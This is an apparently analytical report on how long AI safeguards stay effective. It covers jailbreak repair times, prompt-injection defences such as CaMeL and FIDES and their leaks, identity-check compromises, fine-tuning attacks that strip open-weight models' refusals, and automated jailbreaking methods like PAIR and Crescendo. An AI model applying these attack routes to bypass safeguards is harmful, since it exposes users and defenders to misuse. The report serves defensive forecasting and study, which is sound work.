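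When the researchers retrained the filter only on the original jailbreaks, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks still worked, compared with about 1.3% when they also used the generated examples. A developer with plenty of compute can therefore make up for having seen very few real attacks.

Peng and colleagues chose the variants beforehand, so nobody was attacking the repaired filter directly. They acknowledge that attackers who knew how the repair worked might design new techniques around it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered, and did not estimate how many days a repair would take in practice.

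Detection can take far longer than retraining. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for eleven months on platforms used by its contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026. No attacker had to defeat the filters, and the public products were not affected, but the case shows that a safeguard can be absent for most of a year before its owner reports it.

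Anthropic learned about the Fable 5 bypass within three days of launch because other companies were testing the model and told the government. It has since opened a programme for outsiders to report possible jailbreaks, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it has promised to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. These steps help with jailbreaks that people report, but an attacker who keeps a technique secret and uses it sparingly could still go unnoticed for months.

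### How much of the time the safeguard works

If a safeguard keeps breaking and the developer keeps repairing it, a forecaster can estimate the share of time that it works:

share of time working = mean time to a break / (mean time to a break + mean time to repair).

If a safeguard lasts a mean of 60 days before a break and takes a mean of 18 days to repair, it is effective 60/78, or 77%, of the time. Over a year, it would break between four and five times and be ineffective for about 84 days. The repair time must include the days between the break and its discovery.

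The 60 days is an assumption, used only to show how the calculation works. The 18 days is how long the export controls on Fable 5 lasted, and that time included talks with the government as well as technical work. An ordinary repair could be quicker because it needs no government approval, or slower because the developer isn't losing sales from its best model every day.

The table shows how much the answer depends on both numbers.

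| Mean time to a break | Repair in 1 day | Repair in 18 days | Repair in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 93% | 44% | 13% |
| 60 days | 98% | 77% | 40% |
| 180 days | 99% | 91% | 67% |

A safeguard that breaks every two weeks but takes a day to repair works more of the time than one that lasts six months but takes 18 days to repair. A safeguard that lasts 60 days on average would work only about 15% of the time if each break went unnoticed for eleven months, as with the disabled filters, and then took 18 days to repair.

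The formula also assumes that every repair succeeds. If one repair in five failed and the developer had to start again each time, the average repair would take 22.5 days instead of 18, and the share would fall from 77% to 73%. Attackers keep what they learned from earlier versions, so the time to the next break may shorten even when each repair works.

A high share is less reassuring when a single answer can do lasting damage. Peng and colleagues expect quick repair to work best when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to interrupt. Someone who needs only one afternoon with a jailbroken model can wait for one of the 84 days and will still have the answers after the repair.

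The developer can avoid most of this exposure by shutting the model down as soon as it learns of a break, as happened with Fable 5. The model was offline for the 18 days, so users lost the service but attackers gained nothing from the bypass. Any loss of protection was limited to the about three days between launch and shutdown.

Suppose a developer did this every time, and each cycle had 60 days before a break, 3 days to notice it and 18 days offline for repairs. The model would be available without effective protection only about 4% of the time, but it would be offline 22% of the time, or about 81 days a year, which few customers who depend on it would accept.

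## Isolation, permissions and identity checks

Attackers get past a classifier by finding wording that it misclassifies. Developers can rely less on the classifier by limiting what the system can do. For example, an email assistant with no tool for sending money can't send any, even if an attacker's message gets past the classifier.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In its simplest design, a customer service chatbot picks from a short list of fixed actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order, and never reads the results, so instructions hidden in them can't reach the model. But this chatbot can't read an email and then act on it, which is what most people want an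 assistant to do.

### How CaMeL handles a malicious email

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, is an attempt to allow this safely. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced the system, which builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but sees only the user's request. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but has no tools.

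Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose an attacker sent that email and hid two instructions in it: forward the whole inbox to the attacker, and give the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

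1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder there. The privileged model hasn't seen the email, so the attacker can't influence the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
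3. The quarantined model reads the email and may well obey it. But it can't forward anything, and the interpreter accepts only an email address as its answer. The most it can do for the attacker is return the wrong address.
4. The interpreter gives that address the same tags as the email it came from.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email, which allows only recipients the user already trusts. The attacker's address isn't among them, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

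The tags are CaMeL's main addition to the two-model design. Without them the reminder would have gone to the attacker, because sending a reminder was part of the plan. No component has to recognise that the email is malicious. However, the interpreter would also stop the reminder if the email were legitimate and Bob had a new address.

### The cost in usefulness

Researchers usually measure this loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack environments. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%. Other teams later reran CaMeL and got much lower rates. *SecureClaw* (2026), which adapted CaMeL's released code to its own tests, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, or 30%. A rival design in the same comparison completed 59.

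*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks. CaMeL completed 67 to 71% of them with its policies off, depending on the model, and 37.5% with them on. With so few tasks, the 95% interval around 37.5% runs from about 11% to 64%. CaMeL also uses more computation. For the median task, it needed 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

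CaMeL is one of several designs based on information-flow control, which means labelling data and restricting where it may go. Microsoft's FIDES labels each piece of data by whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. Combined data gets a label at least as strict as each source's. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carl may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, whereas the planning model in FIDES can choose to read untrusted data partway through a task, after which FIDES restricts what the model can do.

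In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
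| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Adding policies cut the number of attacks that the ordinary agent let through from 152 to zero, and FIDES with policies also let through none. The policies therefore provide the security. They also reduce the agent's usefulness, and the more elaborate design of FIDES mostly restores some of it.

Stronger reasoning models can complete more tasks under these restrictions. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, because o1 made fewer mistakes with the hidden data. But a better model still can't complete a task that the policy forbids. In 44% of the banking tasks, the agent has to read data before it can tell what to do, for example when the user asks it to follow the instructions in a file. CaMeL with policies completed 18 of 48 banking runs with each of the two models that Garby and colleagues tried.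 Failures caused by poor planning should therefore become less common with each model generation, while those caused by forbidden tasks should persist.

This affects how long the safeguard lasts, because a company that loses half its assistant's usefulness may switch the policies off. To make that less likely, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model what the policies are. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals. Some of the reduction in approvals comes from asking users about data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving each job, but if the email is malicious, the user has approved all ten.

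### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add an action to the plan, and that no action runs unless it satisfies the policy. This guarantee is much stronger than any that a filter can provide, and it applies to attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it also leaves a lot uncovered.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the content is true. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. An attacker who can write to the calendar can't change the recipient, but can change what the email contains. CaMeL also doesn't restrain the user, whose request it treats as fully trusted. When a user asks for help with malware, there is no injection for CaMeL to stop.

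An attacker may also be able to choose among actions already in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Since the planner can't see the screen, it has to write instructions in advance for whatever might appear. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading undefended agents. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Checks against this trick have to judge whether a picture is what it seems, so they have the same weaknesses as a filter.

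The guarantee also depends on the policies. CaMeL defines these in separate code for each tool, and *SPA* (2026) points out that every one must be correct and complete for the system to be secure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of defences, notes that even correct policies can be unsafe in combination. For example, one policy might let the assistant copy reports into a shared folder while another lets it invite outsiders to that folder. Each action looks acceptable by itself, but together they leak the reports.

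*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. The system can enforce a rule such as "never disconnect a computer without approval from the response team" across every path the plan might take. It has to simplify loops to do so, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan, and somebody still has to think of the rule.

### Flaws in the software and in the approvals

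Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's interpreter, one of which involves a line of code that doesn't run. Suppose a program starts with a note that the customer is rich, and deletes the note if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the deletion never happens, so the interpreter doesn't tag the note as depending on the balance. The program can then email an outsider whenever the note is there, and the outsider learns that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since 1974.

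The other leak arises because CaMeL retries programs that fail. Whether a policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, and the interpreter doesn't track the code that handles retries. Enough retries could reveal the whole secret, one bit at a time. An attacker would presumably still need the privileged model to write a suitable program, which is hard to bring about because that model never reads the attacker's text. The leaks make the guarantee incomplete, but they don't yet amount to a practical attack.

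A more practical weakness appears when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no extra policies. One agent read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The researchers hid an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data, but the coordinator put a summary of that data into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the request as if a user had written it, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

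The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the fix. A company that saw only the 0.2% might have concluded that protecting each agent separately was enough, even though an attacker could exploit a hole in the design.

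Human approval can fail in a similar way if it is too broad. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a user who has to approve each message before her agent sends it. If her approval means "you may send one message", a hidden instruction can make the agent send her private data first, and the software then blocks her real reply. If she approves the exact text, the attacker can get only the reply she meant to send. Even then, an attacker who can measure the reply's timing precisely could learn whether the private data was identical to the reply.

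Having Alice approve the exact text helps only if she reads it. Willison worries that people who see constant requests for permission will start approving everything, and mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. For forecasting, this means an approval step loses effectiveness faster when people get more requests per day. A better model may reduce the number of requests, but attackers can also use a better model to write more convincing ones.

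### Stronger models as flaw-finders and proof-writers

The software that enforces these limits may contain flaws that nobody has found, and AI is getting better at finding them. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify, which suggests the company considers this ability a realistic danger. A safeguard that has lasted two years because nobody examined its code closely could fail soon after attackers get a model that can find its flaws.

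Defenders can use the same models before attackers do. The code they most need to check is fairly small, and a repaired flaw usually stays repaired. Defenders can also prove that certain kinds of flaws don't exist.

Dongol proved one such result with a program that checks every step of the reasoning. Suppose an agent follows a fixed plan and, before it first reads anything untrusted, the software permanently removes every tool the agent could use to carry out a hidden instruction. Hidden instructions then can't make the agent leak anything it wouldn't have leaked anyway. But if the software removes the tools even one step after an untrusted email arrives, a hidden instruction can make the agent send a message before the tools are gone.

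The theorem assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single action, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees messages but not their timing. It doesn't cover several agents working together, tampered tools, or agents that decide each step as they go. It also doesn't address usefulness. For example, an assistant that loses its email tool when it reads the first message can't reply to that message.

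Garby and colleagues went further and proved properties of the software that runs their agent. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, about twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent could do such tasks only because its design lets it treat some untrusted data as trusted when the request calls for it. Removing that ability blocked the attack, but the agent then completed fewer tasks.

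The proofs cover the interpreter but can't establish that a policy is sensible or that a bank's own software is secure. The benchmark's banking tools were simulations written in the same verified language, but a real deployment would connect to a mail server, a browser and an operating system, which together have far more code and no such proof.

Stronger models will therefore probably make the core of these designs more durable, since developers can use them to search for flaws and help write proofs. The connected software is more at risk, especially where a company is slow to install patches. The net effect depends on whether defenders can run a new model on their own code before attackers can use it to look for flaws there.

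A stronger planning model can also undermine isolation, even when the code has no flaws. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model found a clever solution, a program with a branch for every available tool, but this let an attacker who wrote the file choose what the agent did. Policies would still limit the damage, but a company that relies only on the two-model design shouldn't assume that a smarter planner is safer.

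### Checking who the user is

Isolation protects users from attackers, but developers also need to stop some users from misusing the model. In cybersecurity, attackers and professionals often make the same requests, so an identity check uses information from outside the conversation to establish who is asking and what they are authorised to do.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes a programme that gives vetted companies and security professionals access to its most capable models for work that could help either attackers or defenders. Applicants provide identification and explain their professional use. OpenAI doesn't expect this to prevent all misuse, and combines it with its other safeguards. When OpenAI launched its earlier programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, it said approved users still had to follow rules against stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

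Identity checks don't depend on judging text, so they usually fail because of a fraudulent application, a stolen account or an insider. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a private online group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, since its release. The group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the model's location using leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* notes that the group didn't need a traditional software flaw.

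If the report is right, the access rule failed almost immediately by the strictest standard, that no unapproved person gets in. By a standard based on harm, the rule might still have counted as effective, because the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. The group got in without a jailbreak, so even a perfect classifier for harmful text would not have kept them out.

The number of approved accounts matters a great deal. Suppose each account has a chance *h* per month of falling into the wrong hands, and there are *n* accounts. If these events are independent, the chance that a month passes with no compromise is

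(1 − *h*)^*n*.

If *h* is 0.1% and there are 50 accounts, the chance of a month with no compromise is 95%, and the first compromise would take about 20 months on average. With 5,000 accounts, that chance is under 1%, and the developer should expect about five compromises a month, even if the model is the same. Real compromises aren't independent, because a single careless contractor can expose many accounts at once.

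A stolen account does less damage than a public jailbreak in one respect. Thousands of strangers can copy a jailbreak from a forum, but if they all shared one account, the developer would easily notice and could close it. The time it takes to discover a compromise therefore matters as much as the time until the first one occurs. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access to Mythos when the story came out.

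Identity checks also protect partly by keeping out people who would have done no harm. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to refuse penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and requests to write code that exploits flaws until the company has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. A large company can prove its identity fairly easily, but a student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a freelancer in a country the developer doesn't serve may have no way to, although their code needs defending too. A developer can make the safeguard last longer by approving fewer people, so a safeguard may last a long time partly because many defenders were denied access.

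### What should last beyond the next model

Withholding a permission is the most likely of these protections to keep working after a change of model, as long as the software enforcing it has no exploitable flaw and nobody adds the withheld tool. CaMeL's tags and policies should also keep working, but they also need somebody to review them whenever the company connects a new tool, data source or agent. Many companies will probably add such connections more often than they change models, so the date of the latest connection may be a better guide than the model's age to how much longer the protections will work.

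Forecasters should have much less confidence in the parts that depend on judgement, such as human approvals, checks on what a screen shows, and any rule that lets the agent decide which untrusted data to trust. They should retest these parts with each new model, as they would a language filter.

Identity checks can stay effective through several model generations if the developer keeps the number of accounts small, controls its contractors' access and closes stolen accounts quickly. The harm from a failure still grows as models become more capable. An intruder may do far more harm in a week with next year's model than in a week with this year's, even if the chance of getting in hasn't changed.

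## Models that anyone can download

An identity check works only while the developer controls who can use the model. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can run a copy without an account. They can remove its built-in safeguards with nobody watching, and try as often as they like. If the open model is as capable as a closed one, attackers have no reason to get past the closed model's safeguards.

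### Safeguards in the attacker's hands

Users can switch off any filter that comes with an open-weight model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning can also remove the model's refusal training. Each step adjusts the parameters slightly, based on a batch of examples. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

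A high refusal rate in ordinary testing is weak evidence that a model's safeguards will withstand attempts to bypass them. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later model in the same series as the open-weight Kimi K3, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% when a single short bypass was used.

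Some open models refuse few or no dangerous requests. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of UK AISI's hacking tasks, but complied when the testers repeated the request.

A forecaster should assume that refusal training in an open-weight model fails on the day of release, and judge the risk by what the model can do without it. Developers may not have measured those capabilities. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed.

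### Training meant to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues re-tested two of them, RepNoise and TAR, in a study published at ICLR 2025. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions resembles random noise. Its inventors reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR suppresses dangerous knowledge and then trains the model to withstand simulated tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper that presented TAR, tested it against 28 attacks and claims that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

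Qi and colleagues first repeated the attacks that each defence's inventors had used, running each one five times and shuffling the training examples differently each time. At two of the settings tested against RepNoise, the most successful run made the model about as harmful as one with no defence. They tested TAR on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. TAR's inventors had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack scored over 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

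Using standard training software and slightly changing the training schedule also made the attacks more reliable. A model trained with an early version of TAR still had some of the knowledge that TAR was meant to remove. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format, its score rose from about 25% to over 45% without any fine-tuning.

The inventors' second version fixed the chat-format problem, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions. It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the untreated model. Few developers would publish such a damaged model, so its resistance to tampering has little practical value.

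Qi and colleagues warned against relying on such methods because an attacker with a private copy needs only one successful run. Suppose each run has a one in five chance of breaking the defence. An inventor who tests it once will probably see it hold, but an attacker who makes five independent runs has a 67% chance of breaking it.

They recommend making limited claims about safeguards, like those made for safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A forecaster could learn from a similar rating for a model how much effort one kind of attack takes, but not how long the safeguard would last against every kind.

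Later attacks on these defences were even simpler. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports methods that needed very little computing power and raised attack success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model that never learned dangerous material should take longer to retrain than one that learned it and has a safeguard suppressing it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strongest filter removed the 8 or 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The filtered models scored much lower than unfiltered models on tests of those subjects and about the same on unrelated tests.

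The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

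Filtering did not help when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models less likely to answer these questions correctly, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could find it without the model. A more capable model could still help by explaining and combining several passages, so this weakness may matter more as models improve.

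Ten thousand steps also cost little. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the cost at about $200, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts it below $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make and cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. But once someone assembles and shares a suitable collection, later attackers pay only for computing.

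### Newer tests of data removal

Two studies from October 2026 give reasons to doubt that filtering training data works for long. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences and the effects of mutations. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. Fine-tuning the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, cost $47 to $79. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so the cost of data would do little to deter an attacker.

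*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. After brief fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 58.5% on the questions it had trained on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. Preprocessing that took little compute and didn't change the filtered model's original answers raised its score to 69.3%.

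Rosati and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. On questions the models had not trained on, preprocessing raised the score from 45.3% to 54.0%, closing only a little over half of the gap to the unfiltered model's 60.0%. They also ran each test only three times, for 293 steps, so the results don't show what would happen over thousands of steps.

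A newer method may resist attack for longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and, at intervals during the original training, trained the model to do badly on it. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to *Deep Ignorance*, a $200 attack would cost $4,000, which a small organisation could still afford. The result comes from the method's inventors, and the histories of RepNoise and TAR are a good reason to wait for somebody else to attack the method.

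So far, larger models don't seem to fill in the missing knowledge by themselves. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtered language models improved more slowly on the removed subject as computing power increased. In the protein study, as models grew, the filtered ones gained only about 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral mutations, but 99% as much on other mutations. These results count against the earlier prediction that stronger models would work out more of what is missing, although the protein models had at most 3 billion parameters and leading models are far larger.

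The cost of undoing the filtering rose with model size, from roughly $15 for a protein model with 650 million parameters to between $47 and $79 for the largest model. But much of the increase comes from the largest model needing about four times as much computing per token. Until somebody tests much larger models, a forecaster should assume that filtering will delay a competent group by days, not months, if the group already has the right data.

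### How far open models are behind

A closed model's safeguards stay useful only until an equally capable open model is released. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Its newest figure, reported in July 2026, is four to seven months for hacking.

The lower end of that range comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The upper end comes from a simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from November 2025. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

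Other tests give different lags for the same models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models on a general index of ability, and CAISI (2026) combines benchmarks from five domains.

| Test | Lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| General index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | over 7 months | just under 7 months |
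| CAISI, five domains | about 8 months | no figure |

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, was the strongest open-weight model at hacking when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. It scored 32% on a benchmark for building exploits (programs that take advantage of a known software flaw), compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained the ability to run any code they chose in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

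On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company, but small and poorly defended ones may be at risk.

The joint assessment doesn't convert these scores into months. The 4 to 7 month figure compares open models with closed ones released by February. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, so the lag for those newer abilities may be longer than 4 to 7 months. If the American models in the joint assessment included those two, Kimi K3 had not caught up with them after about three months, which gives only a minimum for the lag.

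### Why the lag depends on the ability

One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at building exploits. A developer can copy only the answers that a closed model gives, so classifiers that block working exploits may also keep them out of a rival's training data. That would lengthen the rival's lag in building exploits.

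This remains a guess, but GLM-5.2's results fit it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Closed models probably help with these tasks more freely because defenders need that help every day. One of the firms, Graphistry, suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody has proved it.

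Long tasks may add to the lag because they require planning as well as knowledge. When an open model stalled partway through the simulated attack, UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or had lost track of the plan. The lag in biology could also change separately from the lag in hacking, for example if open-weight developers filtered biological material out of their training data.

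Price affects when attackers switch to open models. A run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker might choose to run a weaker open model seventy times rather than run a better closed model once and risk losing the account. The closed model's safeguards could then lose much of their value before an open model fully catches up.

A forecaster should use the lag for the ability that a safeguard protects. If nobody has measured that lag, the forecaster could use a range of 2 to 10 months, which covers most of the lags these groups have measured since late 2024. The forecast also has to account for the chance that the safeguard fails sooner.

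### Using the time to prepare

A temporary safeguard may be worth building even if an unprotected model will arrive within a year, because it can give defenders time to adapt. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes this case using what she calls adaptation buffers. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner* describes these as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and wide access to it. For forecasting, it is more useful to measure the buffer from when defenders learn of the ability to when malicious users can use it.

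Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that making the most of this time is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could partly enforce those limits because a weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas anyone can copy a published model.

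The alternative is adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the harm expected from an ability once it has spread to a given extent. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a restricted closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable one. The safeguard only has to last until that work is done.

Suppose a new closed model can find 600 flaws in a hospital group's software, and the staff can fix 100 a month. If an equally capable open model is released after five months, attackers will find the 100 flaws that remain. If the closed model's safeguards fail after two months, attackers will find 400. A safeguard that lasts two years protects the hospitals no better than one that lasts five months, because attackers can use the open model by then.

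The benefit depends on someone fixing the flaws. If the hospital group waits four months to begin, 500 flaws will remain when the open model arrives. Organisations have several reasons to wait. Fixes cost money now, an attack may never come, and nobody can tell them exactly when the buffer will end. A strong safeguard may make delay more likely by keeping early attacks rare.

Access rules can also leave some defenders without the time the buffer is supposed to give them. A volunteer who can't pass the developer's identity check may not get a model that strong until the day attackers do.

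Defenders may need longer than the lag even if they start immediately. A software company can often publish a fix within days, but a hospital may have to replace equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates. If that takes three years, a seven-month lag gives the hospital less than a fifth of the time it needs. Defences against biological attacks can take even longer, since they may require new vaccines, laboratories or laws. Against such attacks, a safeguard that lasts only as long as the lag delays the danger but leaves most of it in place.

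## Estimating what stronger models do for attack and defence

Attackers can use an open-weight model to write jailbreaks for a closed one. They remove the open model's refusals, give it a harmful request, and let it keep rewording the request until the closed model answers. A stronger open model should be better at this, but a stronger closed model may also be harder to jailbreak. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects by having models attack each other in more than 600 pairings.

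### Models that attack other models

The researchers fine-tuned 22 open-weight models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they would agree to act as attackers. The 29 targets ranged from models with about a billion parameters to closed ones such as OpenAI's o3. Each attacker tried to get answers to the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. It used up to four methods:

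- **PAIR.** The attacker writes a prompt, sees the target's answer and a score for it, and tries again.
- **TAP.** The attacker writes several prompts in each round and continues from the two that scored best.
- **PAP.** The attacker bases each prompt on a different persuasion technique and doesn't learn from earlier attempts.
- **Crescendo.** The attacker leads up to the harmful request over a conversation, and takes back any message that the target refuses.

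For each pairing of attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues kept the result of the most successful method. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law, scored from 0 to 1. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. The highest success rate against a target followed an S-shaped curve, falling slowly as the target's score approached 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and quickly beyond that.

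Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology, and less strongly with their science and mathematics scores. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers are good at persuasion. This is only a correlation, and stronger models do better in nearly every subject. Still, a forecaster who follows only science and coding benchmarks could miss a model that is unusually good at jailbreaking.

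### The capability-gap curve

To predict success from ability, the researchers first convert every score and success rate with the logit function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

If the attacker scores *a* on the exam and the target scores *t*, the capability gap is

δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*).

It is positive when the attacker is the more capable of the two. The model is then a straight line:

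logit(success rate) = *k*δ + *b*.

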